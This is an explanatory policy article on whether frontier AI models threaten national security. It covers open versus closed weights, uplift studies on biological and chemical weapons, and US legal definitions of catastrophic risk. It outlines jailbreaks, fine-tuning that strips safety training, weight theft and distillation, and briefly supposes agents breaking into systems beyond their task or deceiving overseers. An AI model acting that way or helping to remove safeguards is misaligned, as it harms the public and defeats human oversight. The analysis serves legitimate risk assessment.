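# Whether current AI systems threaten national security, and how developers' answers decide who gets access

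## What would make an AI system a national-security threat?

An AI system becomes a national-security threat when it gives someone a realistic way to do a country grave harm, for instance by killing large numbers of people, shutting down a power grid, stealing military secrets or gaining a lasting military advantage. The companies that build the most capable systems assess this risk before releasing a new one. They have often concluded that existing systems pose no major danger and released them to the public. Since April 2026, they have concluded the opposite about some systems and restricted access to them. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, limited Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved security partners because the models are skilled at finding and exploiting software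 flaws. OpenAI also restricted GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, over fears about biological weapons.

Much of the dispute over these decisions is about evidence, but some of it arises because people use the sentence "current models are not a significant threat" to mean several different things.

### The basic terms

Most of the systems in question are large language models, which take in text, and often images or computer code, and produce text, code or commands for other software. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model.

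The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that "open-source" is a more demanding term, since it traditionally means that code and data are public too, and many developers of "open" models keep those to themselves. The weights are what matter for security, because people can misuse a model without its training data.

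NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, describes what changes when a developer publishes a model's weights. Users can adapt the model for purposes its developer never intended, for far less than the cost of training one from scratch. The developer can no longer see what they do or cut them off. Users can also run the model on their own or rented machines, which keeps a hospital's patient records private but also hides a criminal's requests. Publication is also practically irreversible. For example, the French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass copies directly to each other, so no single party can take them down.

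Safeguards are the measures a developer takes against misuse. Some are in the model's weights, because the developer has trained it to refuse certain requests. Others surround the model, such as filters that screen questions and answers, monitoring for abuse, and checks on who holds an account. Someone who downloads a model can run it without the surrounding measures, and can undo the refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little more on data they choose. Özcan and colleagues point to research in which users weakened a model's safety training this way by accident. Users also get round the safeguards of closed models with cleverly worded requests known as jailbreaks, but the developer of a closed model can watch for these attempts and respond.

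Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with a stated alternative. The amount depends on the alternative and the person. Suppose a student has a 2 per cent chance of producing some toxin with a search engine, and a 6 per cent chance with a model's help. The model triples the student's chances compared with the search engine, but it might add nothing compared with a good textbook and a patient tutor. It might add nothing for a professional toxicologist, whatever the alternative. In July 2024, NTIA wrote that no existing model gave uplift towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons compared with the internet. That finding applied only to the models of its day, not to those of 2026. Marginal risk uses a similar comparison, and is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible.

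### Four routes to harm

The most familiar worry is that criminals or terrorists will use a model to carry out many more attacks, or attacks they could not otherwise manage. *Trump Signs Executive Order for National Security Review of AI Models*, a trade-press article in Daily Security Review, describes a modest example. The security firm Sophos documented criminals using Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model, to automate the development and testing of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. This is ordinary crime, but it would become a national-security matter if it grew enough in scale or the victims were, say, a country's hospitals.

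Rival states pose a different problem. In a July 2026 statement, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said his main fear is that authoritarian governments will build models stronger than America's and use them for permanent military superiority or for repression at home. He argued that whether anyone publishes the weights of such models is irrelevant, because the most dangerous one may be trained in secret and handed straight to an army. Amodei's company competes with the Chinese developers he has in mind, so he has an interest in how these dangers are ranked. His distinction still holds, because an American developer that withholds its own model does not stop a foreign government from building another, though it may deny that government a shortcut. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese users used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which Meta's licence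 forbade.

Theft and copying can also threaten national security indirectly, by moving an ability from a developer who was guarding it to someone who may not. A thief who takes a closed model's weights gets it without the filters and account checks around it, as if it were an open-weight model. A developer can copy a model without a break-in by training a new model on the stronger one's outputs. This method, called distillation, takes much less computing power than training from scratch. Amodei claims that it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it.

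Finally, a model may itself take harmful action that nobody authorised. This is now a practical concern because developers build models into agents, systems that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. An agent might break into a computer system outside its task or deceive the people overseeing it. Amodei groups this danger with misuse, under the heading of "serious alignment problems". Alignment is the fit between what a model does and what its makers and users want. The two dangers are better kept separate because their remedies differ. Checking the identity of account holders may stop a terrorist, but it will not stop a misbehaving agent, which may be running inside the developer's company before anyone outside has an account.

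### Why capability alone is not a threat

A model that can explain how a nerve agent works is a threat only if someone wants to cause harm, can obtain the materials, has the skills the model can't supply, and finds a vulnerable target. NTIA made this point about CBRN weapons, noting that design information may not be the highest barrier because someone still needs expertise and laboratory equipment to make the pathogen or chemical. The availability of materials, people's incentives and legal bans on such weapons also matter.

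Some invented numbers show why this is reassuring and where the reassurance runs out. Say that a would-be attacker has a 20 per cent chance of arriving at a workable design, a 30 per cent chance of getting the materials, a 5 per cent chance of managing the laboratory work and a 30 per cent chance of delivering the weapon. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all of them is

0.20 × 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0009,

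or about 1 in 1,100. Now a model raises the chance of a workable design to 80 per cent. The total rises to 0.0036, about 1 in 280, and the attacker still almost always fails. But suppose the model can also coach the attacker through the laboratory work, and the 5 per cent there becomes 25. The total is then 0.018, about 1 in 56, which is twenty times the original figure. The hardest step has the most room for improvement. An assessment that tests only what a model knows, and not whether it helps people do practical work, can therefore miss most of the danger. These are also chances per attempt, so that the number of people who try matters as much as the odds each of them faces.

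The chain is shorter for cyberattacks because the attacker needs no laboratory and can often reach the target over the internet. The attacker still needs intent, skill and a flaw to exploit. In 2024, NTIA doubted that models would change much here, because attackers already had free tools and might not think it worth the time to rebuild their methods. That reasoning was sensible for models that mostly wrote phishing emails, but it is less convincing for models that find unknown flaws on their own. The same ability can also reduce the number of vulnerable targets if defenders use it first. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with the help of Claude Mythos, according to R&D World.

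Defence may be harder in biology. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He presents this as a question for testing to settle, not as something he has shown. When a model acts without authority, the harm no longer depends on any human wanting it.

### Four things "not a significant threat" can mean

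A developer who calls current models no significant threat may be making any of these claims:

- The model lacks the ability. It cannot do the dangerous task, or help a person do it, even with its safeguards off.
- The model adds little. It can help, but an attacker could get much the same help elsewhere.
- The safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. The ability is there, and the developer keeps it out of the wrong hands well enough.
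- The harm is possible but unlikely. Few people would attempt it, and fewer would succeed.

Kestrel is a hypothetical closed model that, in tests with its refusals switched off, finds unknown flaws in common business software and writes working programs to exploit them. Another company's open-weight model, available for two months, does nearly as well. Kestrel's developer screens requests and closes suspicious accounts, and testers who try to get forbidden help succeed in 3 attempts out of 1,000. Nobody has yet used a comparable model to cause a disaster.

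Kestrel plainly has the ability to be a threat, but whether it is one also depends on how much it adds to what is already available. It adds little compared with the open-weight model, but more than a little compared with a search engine and the hacking tools of five years ago. NTIA favoured such comparisons, but warned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

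The claim about safeguards depends more on circumstances. At a failure rate of 3 in 1,000, an attacker who could make 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of getting through at least once, so safety depends heavily on how fast the developer notices and closes the account. If the developer then publishes Kestrel's weights, or a thief copies them, the screening and the account checks no longer protect anyone, and the claim becomes false even though the model has not changed.

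Most people would call a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year unlikely, but it comes to almost 10 per cent over a decade. A company and a defence ministry could agree on that figure and still disagree about whether it is "significant". The lack of a disaster so far is some evidence about the safety of the models people have had, but much weaker evidence about a new model that can do what those could not. Özcan and colleagues therefore slightly overstated the point when they wrote in 2025 that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models should not be taken as evidence of safety.

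### Where the law draws the line

Legal definitions of severe AI risk raise some of the same questions, and three American texts resolve them differently. President Biden's order of October 2023, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). California's SB 53, reproduced as *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines "catastrophic risk". Trump's order of June 2026, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), relies on the term "covered frontier model".

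| | Order of 2023 (rescinded) | SB 53 (2025) | Order of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the definition | What the model can do, or could easily be made to do | How much harm could follow from one incident | Score on a classified test of cyber ability |
| Size of model | At least tens of billions of parameters | More than 10^26 training operations | No public figure |
| Amount of harm | "Serious risk", with no number | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss | No public figure |
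| Dangers named | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, evasion of human control | CBRN weapons, cyberattack and certain crimes without human oversight, evasion of control | Cyberattack |

The 2023 executive order based its definition on capability and expressly included models whose developers had added safeguards against the dangerous uses. The definition also had a size threshold measured in parameters (roughly, the number of weights in a model), which is a poor guide to ability. NTIA pointed out that newer, smaller models can match older, larger ones. The order used computing power instead to decide which models developers had to report to the government. The interim threshold was 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, presumably because a specialised model can become dangerous with far less computing.

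SB 53's test is whether a model could foreseeably and materially contribute to a loss of a certain size. That size is a political choice, and an earlier draft of the bill set it at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that a draft bill in Congress had adopted California's final figures by June 2026. Because the loss must come from a single incident, thirty unconnected ransomware attacks that cost $50 million each would fall outside the definition, though they would cost $1.5 billion in total.

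Two details of the California wording matter more than the numbers. A cyberattack counts only if the model conducts it without meaningful human oversight, so a hacker who directs Kestrel step by step would seem to fall outside the definition, however much damage followed. The law also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a broadly trained, general-purpose model of the kind at issue here. A developer can therefore argue that its model adds little to what a library or website provides, but not that it adds little to what a competitor's model provides.

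The 2026 order addresses the threat from hacking but omits many others. The director of the National Security Agency decides what score makes a model "covered", and developers may then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. A model with alarming biological skills but mediocre hacking skills would not be covered, though it could have been under the 2023 order and could still be under SB 53. None of the three definitions includes the danger that Amodei ranked highest, a rival government's own models used by its army.

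Outsiders cannot tell where the cyber limit lies. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, objects that the government has long published the limits in its export controls, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* is less concerned, arguing that the science is immature and that the government may want to keep what it learns about offensive abilities secret. This is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but a weak one for hiding the kind of ability that triggers a review, which De Mooy wants published. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October 2026, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed which models it covers among the questions outsiders could not answer.

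## How did the view that existing models are not dangerous become a reason to release them?

Developers were deciding which models were too dangerous to publish several years before any of these definitions existed. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It published the full model nine months later, after finding little sign of misuse. Meta and the US government later reasoned similarly about much more capable models.

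### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared, which were misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and spam and phishing. These are problems of fraud and propaganda, much less severe than the mass deaths that later laws describe. OpenAI still withheld the weights, the training code and the data, and published only a much smaller version. Dario Amodei and his co-authors called this an experiment and admitted they were "not sure that it is the right decision today". According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), some other researchers thought the decision was a smart precaution, while others thought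 it was a publicity stunt.

In May 2019, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release. It explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that it would publish larger versions one at a time and pause after each to study the risks and benefits. Selected partners could examine the larger versions before the public got them.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported at the time |
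|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | People could use the full model to deceive and abuse others at scale |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a model of similar ability |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

The evidence behind OpenAI's November decision was mixed. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, so OpenAI knew that misuse was possible. Its detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output, but in August it had estimated that a working detector would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. The gap matters because most text online is written by people. Suppose that 100 in every 10,000 posts come from a model,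 and that the detector also mislabels 5 per cent of human writing. It would correctly flag 95 model-written posts and wrongly flag 495 human posts, so about five in six flagged posts would be human.

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model anyway, partly because it was only slightly more convincing than the version already in circulation. Readers in a Cornell University survey gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. This is an early example of reasoning from marginal risk. A developer that always compares a new model with its own last release can add a lot of risk over several releases, even if no single increase looks alarming. GPT-2 did no disastrous harm, but the method would have offered no more protection if the model had been more dangerous.

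OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had limits. It wrote that it "cannot be aware of all threats" and that motivated people could build models like GPT-2 without its help. Withholding GPT-2 could therefore only delay others' access to such a model.

OpenAI's good experience with GPT-2 did not persuade it to publish the weights of its next, stronger model. Instead, it offered GPT-3 through an API in 2020. OpenAI (2024) recalled in a submission to the US government that it had wanted revenue and the ability to change people's access if harmful uses appeared.

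### Meta's case for Llama

Meta took the opposite course with its Llama models. In July 2023, it made Llama 2 free for research and commercial use, and Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, defended the decision on BBC radio. He argued that warnings of existential danger concerned "super-intelligent" systems that did not yet exist (The Irish Times, *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'*, 2023). Meta's models were "far, far, far short of that", he said, and "in many ways they're quite stupid". He also called them "great gigantic auto-fill tools" with no intelligence of their own (Taylor, *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually 'quite stupid'*, 2023).

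Wendy Hall, co-chair of the British government's AI review, had compared the release to handing people a template for a nuclear bomb. Clegg called this "complete hyperbole". He also said that developers were already publishing models all the time, and that 350 people had spent months stress-testing Meta's model.

Clegg was probably right about superintelligence, but that was the easiest fear to answer. A model can help someone write phishing emails even if it has no will of its own and is bad at other tasks. The stress-testing was also less reassuring than it sounded, because it could only show how the model behaved with its safety training intact. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of the agency's 2024 report, cites research in which users removed that training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200 while preserving its performance.

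In 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a more ambitious argument for open models in an open letter accompanying a new generation of Llama. TIME reported that he distinguished accidental harm from deliberate harm. He thought open models would cause fewer accidents because more people could inspect and improve them. On deliberate misuse, he argued that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions "will be able to check bad actors with less compute" (computing power).

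A criminal might use a downloaded model to search a bank's software for flaws. The bank can run the same model on far more machines, so it has a good chance of finding and repairing the flaws first. This argument does not depend on the model being weak, so it could justify publishing a dangerous one. It works only if the defender has more computing power than the attacker, uses it in time, and can turn it into protection. A bank may meet those conditions, but a small hospital with no security staff probably won't.

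Biology is a harder case still because defence can take far longer than attack, as Andrea Miotti, director of the campaign group Control AI, told TIME. Extra computing power helps little if the delay comes from making and distributing a drug. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, objected that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". He expected authoritarian states to repurpose models like Llama, and thought countries with weak institutions would suffer most from AI-powered attacks.

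Zuckerberg argued that closing models would not keep them from hostile states. China was good at espionage and would steal the weights anyway, he wrote, so closing them "will not work and will only disadvantage the U.S. and its allies". Miotti retorted that Zuckerberg's answer to theft was to give the technology away. The retort has some force, because few adversaries can steal a closed model's weights as an intelligence service might, but any criminal can download an open model.

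Both sides had commercial and political interests. Zuckerberg suggested that closed developers warned about open models because they sold access to their own models. Meta did not depend on such sales, and it stood to gain if other companies built on Llama. His letter appeared while legislators in California and Washington were considering bills that could have limited what Meta published.

### What NTIA asked and what it found

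Meanwhile, the US government was conducting its own inquiry. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights, and to report to him on their benefits, risks and suitable policy. NTIA, an agency within the department, did this. It received 332 comments, held two public events and reviewed existing research, and it based its findings largely on what the public had told it.

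Under NTIA's test, the danger from an open-weight model that writes persuasive phishing emails would count as marginal only if it exceeded the danger from a closed model, from smaller models and ordinary software, and from open models already in circulation. The third comparison makes sense for a policy on future releases, since nobody can recall the old ones. But as with OpenAI's comparison of each version of GPT-2 with the one before, every release makes the next seem to add less risk.

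The finding that developers could most easily use in their favour was the one on CBRN weapons. NTIA wrote that "no current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift" compared with the internet, a stronger claim than the surrounding evidence supports. A few lines earlier, it wrote that it "remains unclear" how the information from open models compares with what people can find through closed models or search engines, citing an early study of biological attack planning by RAND, an American research institute. In the footnote to the stronger claim, NTIA cited no supporting study and instead gave AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as a possible counterexample.

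NTIA warned that future models might pose a risk, especially if developers trained them on confidential or specialised weapons-related data, or greatly improved their multi-step reasoning. It was less definite about hacking, and thought the most significant near-term risk might be help with phishing and similar deception.

The agency then compared three policies: restricting the publication of model weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. Restriction might keep dangerous tools from criminals and rival states, but it would also hamper safety research by outsiders, might drive investment abroad, and would achieve little if other countries published comparable models. The third policy would leave the government less able to anticipate dangers. NTIA chose monitoring and advised against restrictions "at this time". It said the evidence was insufficient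 either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

Under NTIA's plan, officials would gather evidence, compare it with risk thresholds, and restrict access or take other measures if a model crossed them. They would watch the best closed models closely, because NTIA expected open ones to show similar abilities within months or years. That delay was important because NTIA admitted that evidence of danger "might arise only after" a model's release, when it would be too late to withdraw the weights. If closed models became dangerous first, the government would get some warning before open ones caught up. The warning would help little if the gap were short or if nobody were ready to act on it.

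NTIA conceded that the government could not yet monitor and respond to many of these risks. Six months after the report, Trump rescinded the order that had commissioned it. The advice against restrictions depended on continued monitoring, so it is poor support for releasing a model today unless someone has kept monitoring the risks and repeated the assessment.

### OpenAI's submission to the inquiry

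In its March 2024 comment, OpenAI agreed that existing models posed little catastrophic risk, writing that "even our most capable current models are not rated as especially risky". It also cited its own early study of GPT-4 and biological threats, which had found no significant marginal risk. OpenAI still did not publish GPT-4's weights, which suggests that it did not consider low risk enough to justify publishing them.

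OpenAI explained the value of control with a recent example. With Microsoft's help, it had found hackers working for several states who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations, and had disrupted their activity. It could not have done this if the hackers had run the models on their own machines. The case shows that a developer can discover misuse after release and respond to it, even when earlier tests have found little danger, though it does not show how much the models had helped the hackers. OpenAI also earned money from access to its models, so safety was not its only reason to keep them closed.

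OpenAI and NTIA were also answering different questions. NTIA had to advise the government on whether to restrict publication, while OpenAI's advice was mostly about what developers should do before releasing a model. OpenAI proposed that anyone spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more to build a model should test it for catastrophic risks, whether or not they planned to publish the weights. For an open-weight release, the tests should cover changes a malicious user could make, such as fine-tuning. OpenAI thought developers of cheaper models could skip these tests, because those models seemed much less likely to be dangerous and testing might use up a large part of a small developer's budget. It based this exemption on "current evidence", and the exemption becomes harder to defend as the cost of building a model with a given ability falls.

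OpenAI expected the balance to change. It wrote that the loss of safeguards in an open-weight model had "limited consequences" today, but that a future model might pose severe risks. Society would then need better defences, such as stronger screening of DNA orders, before anyone published that model. OpenAI suggested that developers could give operators of critical infrastructure early access to a model with dangerous hacking skills, so that the operators could repair their systems before its release.

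### Meta's qualification of July 2025

Zuckerberg had also set a limit to his own argument. On a podcast in 2024, he said that it might not be safe to open a model after a significant change in AI capabilities (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). In *Personal Superintelligence*, a public statement of Meta's plans from July 2025, he similarly warned that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

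Two years earlier, Clegg had defended Llama 2 by saying it was far from superintelligence. Zuckerberg now wrote that "developing superintelligence is now in sight". He gave no test results to support this forecast, and the statement it appeared in also promoted Meta's products. He did not say which abilities would make a model too dangerous to publish, or who would decide. The caveat left Meta free either to keep publishing models or to stop. In August 2026, Zuckerberg was again arguing that advanced AI should be "broadly distributed", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026).

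## How much do current models help with biological and chemical weapons?

Current models can help people plan a biological or chemical attack, and they can speed up the research of trained scientists. It is much less clear whether they let an untrained person make a working weapon. When NTIA wrote in 2024 that no model gave uplift compared with the internet, nobody had published a large laboratory test of the question. In the largest test since then, researchers found no significant benefit for beginners, but they used models from mid-2025.

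### The steps between information and a weapon

To make a biological weapon, someone has to choose an agent, obtain or build it, grow enough of it, keep it stable, check that it works, and release it where it will do harm. Making a chemical weapon takes similar steps, with synthesis in place of growth. A text model can help directly with the reading, deciding and planning, for example by summarising papers, comparing options, drafting a procedure or suggesting why an experiment failed. It can't do the manual work or supply a laboratory.

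Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that most of the difficulty remains even when AI helps with planning, because seven steps that each have a 50 per cent chance of working will all succeed less than 1 per cent of the time.

The calculation allows only one try at each step. With three independent tries, the chance of passing a step rises to 87.5 per cent, and the chance of passing all seven to about 39 per cent. Real failures are rarely independent, because a person who doesn't know what went wrong will probably make the same mistake again. A text model can help diagnose failures, and that could be more useful than help with the original plan.

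How good that help is depends partly on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn through practice and struggle to write down, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Researchers at the University of Cambridge point out that many assessments focus on weapon design, where AI could well make a difference, but that nobody can avoid repeated physical testing.

### Two early studies of planning

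The first well-known experiments tested planning only. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which teams of experts played malicious groups planning a hypothetical attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack".

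OpenAI ran a larger study with GPT-4. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course, according to VentureBeat. Within each group, it randomly assigned people to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, then set them tasks about the stages of creating a biological threat. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in the accuracy of the answers, too small to be conclusive. OpenAI relied on this study in its submission to the US government two months later.

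Both studies were small and could easily have missed a modest effect. RAND had 15 groups of three, and OpenAI's comparisons within each population involved 50 people. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought the two reports were more useful for designing better research than as definitive findings. The studies also measured the quality of plans and answers, which may have little to do with whether anyone could put them into practice, and the models they tested are now several generations old.

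### What a virology test measures

Developers can't run a human study for every model, so they rely heavily on question-and-answer tests. One of the most widely used tests is the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Its questions describe problems with laboratory work and ask for a solution. Three dozen leading experts took portions of the test and averaged 22 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models in May 2026 scored between 55 and 61 per cent on their own.

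These scores show that models have a lot of practical knowledge, including knowledge that textbooks often omit, but not that a beginner can use it. The questions come from experts, who know which details matter and describe them in the right terms. A beginner may not notice that an experiment is failing, may leave out the detail that would explain why, and may not recognise a wrong answer.

A study by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities suggests that much of a model's ability is lost when novices use it. On the virology test, novices with access to models scored 28 per cent, about half what the latest models score alone, though the comparison is loose because the models may not have been the same. The novices still beat the experts' average, and across the study's tests they consistently did better than people who had only the internet. However, all the tasks were done on a computer.

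A high score on the virology test is only indirect evidence about weapons, because the test excludes explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report counts 279 questions in the full test, where Hindustan Times counted 322, and gives results only for the 107 that don't require images. A model that does well on those may do worse when it has to interpret a photograph of a cell culture. The report also uses the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons. Its subject matter is more relevant to weapons, but it still tests only knowledge.

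### A laboratory trial with beginners

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical work directly. Active Site, a nonprofit research group in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests.

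Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. They received training in safety and in using language models, but none in biology. They had to work out for themselves how to do each task and which materials to choose, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

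The tasks stood in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The core steps were keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. A preliminary task covered measuring liquids, and a final one covered measuring RNA.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Chance that the model group would do at least this well if models made no difference |
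|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 76% |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 6% |
| Completed the cell task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 2.5% |

By convention, researchers call a result significant if the chance in the last column is below 5 per cent. The main result was far above that threshold, and the overall result for the cell task was just above it. The result in the last row is below it, but it leaves out people who dropped out and is one of many comparisons in the study, so it is weaker evidence than it looks.

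"No significant difference" means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large one. Because so few people completed the core sequence, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the data and the statistical model's assumptions, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true multiplier lies in that range.

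If 20 in 100 beginners could complete a task with the internet alone, access to a model would change that number to about 15 at the bottom of the interval, 28 at the central estimate and 52 at the top. A biosecurity official might be relaxed about 15 and alarmed by 52, and the trial can't rule out either. The results do make a tenfold increase on such a task look very unlikely, at least for these models and users. The researchers put the probability of some positive effect at 85.5 per cent, but they devised this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

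The trial was also too small to answer its main question. Its designers had assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group would complete the core sequence. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The team acknowledged in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". Two more successes in the model group would have raised its rate to 7.8 per cent, and the main finding would have been that models helped slightly.

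The group that used the models did better on finer measurements. It completed the cell task about six days sooner, and a larger share of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. People who get further in eight weeks might finish if they had longer, although partial progress is not itself a danger because an attacker needs a finished product.

It is also reassuring that about 94 per cent of the participants did not complete the core sequence, even though Active Site had given them a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. They didn't have to obtain anything suspicious, hide what they were doing, or join the separate tasks into one project. But they had at most 156 hours each, which a determined attacker could easily exceed.

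The result surprised experts and experienced forecasters, who had predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the model group would succeed. One of the trial's senior authors wrote in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that several people had lowered their estimates of the risk as a result. The result suits the AI industry, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped to fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. According to the paper, the funders had no authority over the design, and the blind assessment of samples makes it hard to see how they could have influenced the outcome.

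### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the trial participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, and found that the models often gave wrong answers on a part of the DNA task that required no manual skill. In that part, participants had to work out which pieces of DNA would fit together and which method would join them. Many readers took the trial as confirmation that tacit knowledge is the real barrier, but the paper identifies these wrong answers as another cause of the result.

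The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made their last attempt with a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the manual part could therefore be as high as 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent based on the original count. The 29 may also have been the more able participants, so others might not have done as well with the same advice. Still, a good part of the failure seems to have come from the models rather than from beginners' lack of manual skill.

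Developers can correct bad advice with a better model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had held participants back, and handled badly worded questions better. They concluded in November 2026 that a trial with newer models might find more uplift, but they still discussed such trials as future work. Until someone publishes one, the best evidence about beginners in a laboratory concerns models that are more than a year old.

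The trial revealed difficulties that better answers may not remove. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video can show things that a written explanation can't. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to complete the cell task. Those using the models also lost confidence in them, while those without them became more convinced that they were missing something useful.

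### Anthropic's findings on Mythos 5

Anthropic reached a more worrying conclusion about a newer model and more skilled users. In June 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". The assessment relied mostly on tests of an earlier version with its refusals removed. Anthropic also judged that the model fell short of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, because it could not replace most of the world-class specialists such work requires. The company called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

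The strongest evidence came from a defensive exercise in which six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a way to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and three came from other fields. Two of the three non-specialist teams produced better strategies than any of the specialist teams. Independent graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

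Anthropic thought the result suggested that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That is a reasonable reading, but six teams is a very small sample, and all of them had the model. With no unaided teams for comparison, the time saved is only the graders' estimate. The exercise also ended with a written strategy, and nobody had to show that it worked on a plant.

For chemical weapons, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had access to the model with three who had only the internet. None were weapons specialists. Those with the model did significantly better and felt it had made up for expertise they lacked. Their attack plans were plausible on paper, but untested physical assumptions and the difficulty of producing larger quantities still limited them. The model made arithmetic mistakes and presented invented figures as confidently as those it had looked up. A trained chemist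 can catch such errors by checking the calculation, but a beginner might not know to check.

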